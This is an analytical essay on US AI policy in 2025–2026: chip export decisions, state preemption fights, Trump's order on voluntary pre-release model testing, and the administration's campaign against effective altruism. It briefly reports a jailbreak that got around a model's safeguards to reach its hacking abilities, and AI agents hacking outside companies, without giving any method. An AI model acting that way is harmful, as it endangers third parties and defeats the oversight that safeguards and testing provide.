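A week before leaving office, Biden's officials announced a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. Close allies could buy them freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and others under US arms embargoes could buy none. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one and drop the limits on how much computing power a country could buy. Nvidia had attacked the whole rule from the start. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration scrapped the rule.

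Policy on chip sales to China changed direction twice. In April the administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, which the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July, after Jensen Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences for the chip, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. On December 8 Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue.

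These decisions are hard to reconcile with the action plan, which came out nine days after the H20 announcement. The plan describes denying foreign adversaries advanced computing power as a national security matter, and proposes location checks on chips and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* strongly endorses that passage, and the company criticised the H20 reversal.

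Sacks argued that if Chinese companies could not buy American chips, Huawei would win their business and use the money to catch up. His opponents replied that Chinese laboratories lacked computing power more than anything else. Goldman cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China within three months. Sacks's side could take this as proof that controls don't work, while his opponents could see it as proof of how badly China needed the chips and how weak enforcement was.

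Accelerationist ideas explain little of the policy on chip exports. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not mention chip exports, and Andreessen wanted America to stay ahead of China, but people on both sides of the dispute claimed to want that. Nvidia gained the most, and its chief executive could speak to the president directly. A government that takes a quarter of the revenue from a sale is also very different from the free market described in the founders' notes.

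### Requests and results

The table compares requests with what the government had done by the end of 2025. Requests with no other source cited come from submissions that Carvão and colleagues quote.

| Request | Who made it and when | What the government adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal Biden's AI order | Trump, December 2023; Republican platform, July 2024 | All of it, on January 20, 2025 |
| Put federal rules above state AI laws | Ramaswamy and colleagues for a16z, OpenAI, Google, Meta and True Ventures, March 2025 | Partly: the plan uses federal funding to put pressure on states |
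| Regulate harmful uses, not model development | Ramaswamy and colleagues for a16z, March 2025 | Mostly: no new duties for developers, but also a review meant to relax past enforcement |
| Support open models | Ramaswamy and colleagues for a16z, IFP, Meta and IBM, March 2025 | Yes |
| Confirm that copyright law allows AI training | Ramaswamy and colleagues for a16z and OpenAI, March 2025 | No, apart from Trump's spoken support |
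| Create a National AI Competitiveness Institute | Ramaswamy and colleagues for a16z, March 2025 | No: the plan expands an existing pilot |
| Exempt AI infrastructure from some environmental reviews | OpenAI, March 2025 | Yes, for data centres |
| Keep the three-tier chip rule, with changes | OpenAI, March 2025 | No: the administration scrapped the rule |
| Require tests for critical national security risks | Anthropic, March 2025 | Partly: tests are voluntary |
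| Restrict exports of certain model weights | Anthropic, March 2025 | No |
| Set up a centre for sharing AI security threats | True Ventures, March 2025 | Yes |
| Limit AI companies' liability through a "SAFETY Act for AI" | True Ventures, March 2025 | No |
| Avoid government action against ideological bias | Cato Institute, during the 2025 consultation | No: Trump ordered such action |
| Require regular bias audits | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, March 2025 | No |

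a16z did well on the broad direction of policy and less well on specific requests. The requests that succeeded outright mostly had several backers or cost the government little.

### What a match in wording can show

Some passages in the plan closely resemble the comments. The plan lists electricians and "advanced HVAC technicians" (who install heating and cooling systems) among the workers AI needs. OpenAI had named the same two trades, but anyone listing these jobs would probably include both because data centres need wiring and cooling. Perault wanted an "AI-Ready Data Initiative", and officials promise "AI-ready" scientific datasets in the plan, though the Commerce Department was already using that term in 2024. The plan also includes "AI Centers of Excellence", which the policy institute of the venture capital firm General Catalyst had recommended.

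If staff did copy from a submission, the finished plan would not necessarily show it. The first page of OpenAI's submission says the government may reuse its contents "without attribution", a sentence that the White House had asked commenters to include. A company that wants something from a new administration will borrow its vocabulary, as OpenAI did from Trump and Vance, so a phrase that appears in both a submission and the July plan may have started in the White House in January.

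How much a match reveals depends on how likely it was to occur anyway. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

odds of influence after seeing the match = odds before × (chance of a match with influence ÷ chance of a match without it)

Suppose a reader initially thinks it equally likely that a16z did or did not influence the plan's passage on open models. Suppose also that the plan had a 90% chance of supporting open models if a16z influenced it and a 70% chance if not, since so many others wanted the same thing. Seeing that support in the plan then raises the probability of influence only from 50% to about 56%. For an unusual request, with chances of 50% and 10%, it would rise to about 83%. These numbers are illustrative, but a rare proposal such as the threat-sharing centre is better evidence of influence than a popular one for the same reason. Still, other industries had run similar centres for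 decades, so True Ventures need not have been the source.

In formal rulemaking, an agency publishes a draft, must answer significant comments and then publishes a final rule, so researchers can see what changed. *DOCKET* (2026), which used language models to study this process, found that agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%, and sometimes put a commenter's own words into the final rule. The White House published no draft of the action plan and did not have to answer comments, so researchers cannot study the plan in the same way.

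Written comments may not be the main way to influence policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the evidence people cited in 2,664 comments on 40 potential AI regulations. Its findings complicate the idea that industry controls what regulators know through public comments alone. Companies with friends in the White House can also contact them directly.

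Some of the comments used accelerationist language. Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025), from an openly accelerationist group, argues for "permissionless" AI development. NetChoice (2025), a trade association for internet companies, cited Andreessen's view of AI's importance with approval. The word "permissionless" does not appear in the plan's recommendations, although officials call for a "try-first" culture in American industry. Dated drafts, or emails between officials and companies, could show who suggested each provision and when, but the White House has not released any.

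## Where the influence met resistance: state laws and model testing

In its July 2025 action plan, the White House used federal funding to pressure states over their AI laws because it had no power to cancel them. Congress could have cancelled the laws, but the Senate had refused three weeks earlier. A second dispute began in spring 2026, when a new Anthropic model led officials to consider testing frontier models before release. In both disputes, some Trump supporters opposed the accelerationists.

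### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to Trump's main tax and spending bill. Section 43201(c) would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions. Preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter, usually replaces them with a national standard, but the moratorium included no replacement rules. This went further than a16z's published request, which was for the federal government to lead in regulating models.

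The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, so one member switching from yes to no would have defeated it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no.

Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to fiscal matters, so Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already objected to the House version, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the Senate to drop the moratorium.

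Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the decisive Republican. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium that exempted some laws on child safety and artists' likenesses, but abandoned it about a day later, saying it could still let large technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. Josh Hawley of Missouri also opposed the moratorium, partly because he distrusted the same companies.

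On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote "a clear rejection" of the attempt, but the margin exaggerates senators' opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost Blackburn's support and could no longer win. With Democrats united against it, four Republican defections were enough to remove it.

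### Trump's order against state laws

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill (Alvarez, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, 2025). Trump backed them, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). This attempt also failed, and the White House returned to a plan for an executive order. Joe Allen, an ally of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, warned that leaving AI to technology companies and weak legislators would badly hurt Trump (Axios, *What Trump could do next on state AI laws*, 2025).

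Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, creating a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose some of their federal broadband money. Under the order, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios were to draft a proposal for Congress that would not override state laws on child safety. That exemption dealt with part of Blackburn's objection.

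The order did not cancel any state law. Unless Congress acts or authorises an agency to make a rule, government lawyers have to convince a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, has objected to each of the administration's moves because the administration cannot override state laws itself, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

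In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement that would create such a conflict. Federal law bans deceptive business practices. Under the administration's theory, a state law conflicts with that ban if it forces developers to alter truthful outputs, for example to avoid discriminatory results. The commission said federal rules could displace Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

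Colorado had already scaled back its 2024 AI act by then. The act was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14 that mostly requires companies to give people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

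Colorado's retreat is the best evidence that the administration's pressure worked, though the lawsuits probably hastened a change the state was already considering. Polis had expressed doubts about the act when he signed it, and legislators had postponed it in August 2025, months before Trump's order.

### The state laws that passed anyway

Three large states, California, New York and Illinois, passed laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. The first, California's SB 53, replaced Scott Wiener's vetoed SB 1047. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares all three laws. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the Illinois law's audit rule.

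| Law | Status | Main duties for large developers | How it compares with earlier versions or other states' laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Wiener dropped a plan for independent audits; the law has no shutdown rule or duty of care like those in SB 1047 |
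| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Lost a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm; the maximum first fine fell from $10 million to $1 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two laws, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 | Stricter than the California and New York laws on audits |

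Industry pressure affected the content of the first two laws. Wiener wrote SB 53 after companies and investors helped turn founders against SB 1047, and he based the new bill on transparency instead of liability. In New York, technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for months after the legislature passed the RAISE Act. She signed it about a week after Trump's order, in return for amendments that brought it close to California's law. The most important provision removed was the ban on releasing dangerous models. Without that ban, a developer has to publish how it handles risk but can still decide for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

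Illinois is an exception. Seven months after Trump threatened states with lawsuits, its governor still signed a law that includes the audits California dropped. The super PAC Leading the Future had also spent millions of dollars against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, but if it hoped to frighten state politicians away from AI bills, it failed in Illinois.

AI companies were also divided. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for state laws they preferred, and Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 before it passed. A company that already publishes a safety framework loses little when a state requires one, and gains if its competitors must do the same. Accelerationists therefore lost the argument over whether states should regulate frontier AI, but the resulting rules were mild, and none of the three laws requires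 developers to get permission before releasing a model.

### Where preemption stands in December 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for the law it wanted from Congress. The framework called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to the law firm Proskauer, it also covered child safety, copyright and protection from liability, and the administration wanted Congress to act by the end of the year. Blackburn released a rival 291-page draft at about the same time.

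The most serious bipartisan attempt came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft of the Great American AI Act combined federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

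The same two members' FRONTIER Act is narrower than the administration's executive actions. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about risks, independent audits and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate companies that use AI. But those three duties are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the bill would still limit the kind of state regulation that matters most for frontier models.

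On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would reverse much of this. The federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further. Illinois could probably keep its annual audits, while a state with weaker rules would have to meet the federal standard. Someone would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective. Companies would also still face different rules in different states, so accelerationists would get a national standard without the main benefit they wanted from it.

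By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws, and neither the Justice Department's task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling. SB 53 was in force, and the other two laws were weeks from taking effect. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes a return to the original moratorium very unlikely. Accelerationists had gone from proposing ten years without state or federal rules to negotiating how strong the federal rules should be.

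### How Mythos changed the debate on testing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to selected companies and agencies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. OpenAI soon offered a similar model to a limited group.

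The warning reached people who had little interest in philosophical arguments about AI. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with bank executives. A tool that could break into any major operating system threatened the financial system, whatever anyone thought about the chance of human extinction.

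Bessent became the most prominent supporter of a federal response. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went further and suggested the government might license AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. By early May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting all new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them.

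The resulting draft order followed the milder idea. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners", so that officials could look for dangerous hacking abilities. Early testing also had support from Dean Ball, the main drafter of the 2025 action plan, which was the policy accelerationists liked best. He and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier had already called for a similar "kick the tires" period.

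### The signing that Trump called off

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 in front of technology executives. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying in. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had all spoken to Trump the night before or that morning. According to Semafor, the industry's appeal succeeded because it reached accelerationists at the National Economic Council and in Vice President JD Vance's office. OpenAI, however, supported the order.

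An anonymous source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted". *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes that phrase to Sacks, but the Axios report does not. The same source said that Trump "just hates regulation", so the callers may not have needed to persuade him much. Others complained that the draft gave the Treasury a leading role in cybersecurity, where it had less expertise than other agencies. Politico also heard that the White House was unhappy because some chief executives could not attend.

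According to Gizmodo, Sacks told Trump that companies already cooperated with the government, that a federal review could slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary system might become compulsory.

The first was true, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all had agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI. But this also meant that little of what was requested in the order was new.

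The argument about delay is harder to judge. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have about six models under review at any time if every developer used the full 90 days, or two with a 30-day limit. CAISI might well have struggled with six. But a company can keep developing its next model while officials test the last one, so a review would delay sales and public use much more than research. The delay would help China only if those months of use mattered a great deal.

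The fear of compulsion had some basis, because governments do turn voluntary schemes into law. The drafters had anticipated it by specifying that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing. Neither that clause nor cancelling the order could prevent Congress or a later president from imposing it.

### What changed in the June order

Trump privately signed a revised version on June 2. The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is nearly identical to the leaked draft Gizmodo published.

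| Term | Draft, May 2026 | Signed order, June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised, in the same words |
| Who decides which models are covered | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | The same |
| How officials decide | Classified tests of hacking ability | The same |
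| Who chooses the trusted partners | Developer and government together | The same |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the head of the institute |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Led by the Treasury | The same |

The limit fell by 60 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted it cut to 14. Both versions set a maximum, so a developer could have offered a single week under either. The period ends when the developer shares the model with trusted partners, not when the public gets it, so ordinary users could wait longer than 30 days.

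Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported a larger victory for Sacks. According to its source, he had also secured the voluntary framework and a limit to advanced models. He and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the ban on mandatory licensing. All of these terms were already in the May draft, so the last-minute phone calls can't have produced them, though Sacks and Baasch may have won them in earlier negotiations.

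Readers of the order disagreed about who had won. CSIS concluded that Mythos had changed the administration's approach very little. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans". But Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works for the lobbying firm BGR (2026), thought Sacks had "lost the war", since Trump signed practically the same document twelve days later. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried that such an open-ended order would give officials more ways to control AI.

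Cooksey is right about the text, but the calls had already ruled out anything stronger. Officials were discussing an FDA for AI in early May, and by June the argument was about how long a voluntary preview should last.

### Populist conservatives and the technology right

A few days before the cancelled ceremony, Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to require tests of advanced models. Their position was stricter than anything in the draft. Fortune (2026) said in its headline about the lobbying that much of Trump's movement favoured AI regulation.

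These populists had supported the same candidate as the investors around Sacks, but they saw technology companies as a threat to workers, children and conservative speech. Many had already quarrelled with the technology right over skilled immigration. Because they distrusted Silicon Valley, they took a position on model testing close to that of effective altruists, with whom they have little else in common.

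The populists helped defeat preemption in Congress but could not get mandatory testing from the White House. One likely explanation is that the technology right had the most influence over decisions that depended on Trump alone. A law needs a majority in both chambers, so a few Republicans who answered to worried parents, musicians or governors could stop it. Trump could sign an executive order without Congress, and Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg could phone him.

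Trump's personal views complicate this explanation, since he already disliked regulation. If he had wanted strict testing, the same calls might have achieved nothing.

### Government control without settled rules

Ten days after the June order, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down its new Fable 5 model and the related Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). This was much more forceful than any of the order's terms. Amazon had warned Bessent about a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards and reach its hacking abilities.

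On June 12 the Commerce Department used an export control to order Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those on its staff, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. Anthropic complied by cutting off access for every customer. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, under rules that would also have applied to his competitors.

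According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the government then let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies on June 26. It lifted the restrictions four days later, and Fable 5 was available worldwide from July 1. OpenAI meanwhile limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group, reportedly at the government's request.

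Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something like this in May. They argued that opponents of the draft order had not kept the government out of AI, because officials would still intervene privately and on terms that changed from case to case. They quoted Ball, who called this alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". The blogger Zvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, argues more broadly that governments that fail to prepare reasonable rules end up improvising worse ones in a crisis.

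The prediction was good, but the cancelled signing did not cause the June intervention. Even if Trump had signed on May 21, agencies would have had until July 20 to design the voluntary framework, more than five weeks after the Commerce Department acted. Neither version of the order included rules for when officials could withdraw a model or how a company could appeal. The argument is stronger against the longer campaign to keep any federal rules from becoming law. A statute passed a year or two earlier could have defined what counts as an emergency, what evidence officials need and how long a restriction may last.

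Accelerationists can reply that formal rules would not have stopped officials from using export controls, and that the restrictions lasted less than three weeks, while a permanent review might delay every frontier model. The point about delay is reasonable, but a company planning a product launch or a bank that depends on the model still can't know when the next order will come.

The voluntary framework did little to clarify matters. Officials showed it to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on August 4 but had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The secrecy also hurts the start-ups a16z says it wants to protect, because small developers outside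 the meetings can't read the standards their largest rivals helped discuss.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, questioned the focus on release dates. Companies are in a hurry to launch, so they will press officials to rush any test held just before release. A dangerous model can also do harm inside the company, through misuse or theft. She suggested that a capable agency should assess each company's strongest models regularly, perhaps every three months. The choice between 30 and 90 days would then hardly matter. She called the California, New York and Illinois laws a good first step.

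### Did accelerationists lose control?

404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that effective accelerationists brought this defeat on themselves. There is a good case for the headline by the movement's own standard. The e/acc founders wanted markets to decide how AI develops, but federal officials took a leading model offline and influenced who could use another, with powers that Biden's officials had never used this way.

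In Axios, Basu describes the same months as a success for Sacks and his friends, who weakened the 90-day plan and kept their access to the president. The documents support this account of the June order. Sacks could still delay a policy that much of the administration had already agreed on, even though he was no longer the AI czar.

Access to Trump gave accelerationists considerable power to block formal duties, and by December 2026 there was still no federal licence or compulsory test for AI models. It gave them much less control over how national security officials responded when alarmed. On June 12, officials intervened under an existing export law after the Treasury secretary took a warning from Amazon seriously.

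Some accelerationists may not have minded when the target was Anthropic, which they already regarded as a company of doomers. They had more reason to worry about the limits on GPT-5.6, because OpenAI could not release its new models on its own schedule even though its president had helped fund Leading the Future.

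## The government's 2026 campaign against effective altruism

The founders of e/acc first got together in late-night audio rooms to make fun of effective altruists. Four years later, in September 2026, the Pentagon's technology office was attacking effective altruists from an official account, and President Trump was calling the fear of an AI catastrophe a "hoax".

### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*).

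Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts Coxon's audience at 100 million people. Hopkins instead reports 104 million views, which could include several by the same person. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's reply made it harder to dismiss the warning as the view of one unhappy employee.

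There were other reasons for alarm that month. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that AI agents had hacked outside companies and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all called for slower development. All three run companies that compete with Anthropic.

### A week of attacks

Trump responded on September 14, when he phoned Jensen Huang on stage at the *All-In* summit. "The robots will not be taking over," he said. On social media he compared the fear of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (Moran, 2026) quotes him calling himself "the Hoax Buster".

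By the next day @DoWCTO, the X account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", with a promise that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT". (DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.) Emil Michael, the chief technology officer, told Fox News that EA and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. On September 16 an account linked to the department posted a photograph of Trump with a raised fist, laid over the Pentagon. *P(doom)* (Mathur 2026) gives the caption as "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country".

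Forlini quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alongside these statements, but his words are from February 2026, when he was in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its Claude models. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, as The Next Web reported in October in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. Hegseth insisted on access for every lawful purpose. He accused Anthropic of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to force the military into submission and called its terms of service "defective altruism".

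The Pentagon's September slogan appeared within a week of Coxon's post and seven months after Hegseth attacked Anthropic in similar terms. This makes it hard to accept Gyauch-Lewis's (2026) description of the slogan, in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, as "seemingly unprompted".

### Who wrote the posts and the memo

*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) treats the posts as the administration's campaign, but the account name points more narrowly to Michael's office. He was responsible for what his office published, whoever designed it. The name doesn't show whether the White House approved the posts or an outsider suggested them.

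The Pentagon's technology office clearly coordinated its own messages, since its account posted both the slogan and a clip of Michael's interview. It probably coordinated with Trump too, but that is less certain. The president and the Pentagon attacked the same fears within about a day of each other, but officials often repeat or anticipate a president's line without being told to.

A memo against EA began to circulate in the White House in the week of September 21. Curi and Caputo obtained a copy and report that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. At least one person outside the government therefore helped to make the case against EA, though that person was not necessarily an investor. The memo was probably not the source of the Pentagon's slogans, because the Pentagon had posted them before the memo reached the White House.

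The evidence of investors' involvement is circumstantial. The investor David Sacks was repeating his charge that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was behind the alarm. Huang and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were trying to develop a more positive message about AI. Their companies make a lot of money from AI, so they would want the public to like it whether or not officials had asked for help.

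There is better evidence that industry groups paid for similar attacks. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not disclose a sponsor, but one named Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future. Other campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action, the group that Sacks endorsed.

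The Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies, publishes Model Republic. The qualification "probably" is important. The influencers had been posting for more than a year, so Coxon cannot have been the original reason for the campaigns. The findings suggest that the government and investor-funded groups were attacking the same people in the same months, but don't show that they coordinated.

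Techdirt's *Cool Cool Cool* (2026) described the Pentagon's own secret network of influencers on September 8, the day Coxon resigned. Nothing connects that network to the posts attacking EA, which the Pentagon published under its own name. The difference matters legally because Congress has long barred agencies from spending money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda", and government auditors apply the ban to messages that conceal their official source.

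### Where the slogans came from

Most earlier versions of the campaign's slogans appear in Trump's speeches rather than in posts by e/acc's founders or by investors. This suggests that the campaign did not take its language from e/acc.

| Words used in September 2026 | Earlier use | Connection to e/acc or investors |
|---|---|---|
| "Americanism, not effective altruism" | Trump's 2016 convention speech: "Americanism, not globalism, will be our credo" | None shown |
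| "NEVER be an effective altruist country" | Trump's 2019 State of the Union address: "America will never be a socialist country" | None shown |
| "AI DOMINANT" | Trump's January 2025 order, which called for "global AI dominance" | Indirect: the order gave Sacks a role in writing the action plan |
| "Hoax" | Trump's usual word for the investigation into his 2016 campaign and Russia | None shown |
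| "Doomer Industrial Complex" | Sacks in November 2025 | Direct: Sacks is an investor, though he was also AI czar at the time |

The Pentagon's two slogans are familiar Trump lines with a different enemy. The White House memo's claim that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" is close to Sacks's idea of an industry that manufactures fear, but the wording is different, and by 2026 plenty of people had heard the idea from Sacks.

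The use of memes is also weak evidence. Guillaume Verdon said in 2023 that it was hard to argue with a cartoon frog, and a picture of Trump's fist is similarly hard to argue with. But the White House and the Department of Homeland Security had been posting memes about immigration since 2025, so Pentagon staff had much closer examples within the government.

The government's choice of effective altruism as an enemy is easier to connect to e/acc than any phrase or image. In 2022, few people outside technology and philosophy thought of effective altruists as the main obstacle to AI, but e/acc's founders already opposed "anti-AGI factions of EA" in their notes. Andreessen listed "existential risk" among his enemies in 2023, and Sacks was attacking effective altruists from the White House by November 2025.

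In May 2026 some of Trump's allies suspected that the conservative group Humans First was a fake grassroots ("astroturf") campaign because effective altruists had helped start it. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* identifies Humans First as the group behind the letter on model testing that Steve Bannon and other conservatives signed that month. Sacks shared a blog post making a similar accusation.

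The accusation could therefore have passed from e/acc to investors, then to Sacks and the Pentagon. But Sacks could have noticed on his own that EA donors were paying for policies he opposed, and Hegseth had a separate quarrel with Anthropic. Scribner's account of why Trump's circle turned on EA does not mention e/acc. Mathur does connect the two, but wrongly credits Andreessen with launching e/acc alongside Verdon.

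### The administration's case

Officials mainly make the familiar argument that safety measures would let China overtake the United States. This argument is much weaker against a slowdown that China also joins, but Forlini reports that Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown after Altman and Dario Amodei issued their warnings. Trump could reasonably doubt that China would keep such a deal, but that doubt does not depend on what effective altruists believe.

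Forlini also reports concern within the administration that any AI slowdown could bring down the US stock market, which AI companies' shares had pushed up. This would be a reason to avoid a slowdown even if the danger from AI were real, whereas calling the danger a "hoax" means denying that there is anything to weigh against the economic harm.

The memo mostly attacked the movement's values. According to the memo, EA puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", hypothetical future people over the living, and possible machine minds over Americans. This distorts a real feature of the movement. Many effective altruists think a life abroad matters as much as one at home, but not more, and they often give abroad because the same money can save more lives there. Some also work on animal welfare, and a few on whether AI systems could suffer.

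The author also brought up abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried, the EA donor imprisoned for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Curi and Caputo note that the memo does not directly link the social issues to Amodei. They say it was "drafted with Trump in mind", which may explain why so little of it concerns AI.

EA was an easy target for a Republican administration. In a 2024 survey by the Effective Altruism Forum that Forlini cites, 70% of members leaned left, 68.8% were male and 75% were white, and their average age was 32.4. Some had argued for open borders. A critic could present them as a young, highly educated elite with little in common with Trump's voters.

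In a section on "The Anthropic knot", the memo names Amodei among the people who "built" the EA network. It also names his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy focused on AI safety. These ties are real, and Scribner notes that TIME found deep EA connections among Anthropic's early staff and funders. But EA money also helped the companies the movement supposedly wanted to stop. Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

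People who warn about AI can also have money at stake. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, told people at the UN General Assembly in September that he was "completely terrified" of where the industry was heading. Mathur points out that Tallinn could make billions of dollars from the company's share sale. He says he invests because of his fear, not for profit. Readers can't check his motives, or those of accelerationists, who also own shares in AI companies.

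Even if all the memo's claims about the network were true, they would not show that AI is safe. Whether Hubinger was right to agree with Coxon depends on how well Anthropic can control its models, not on his social circle.

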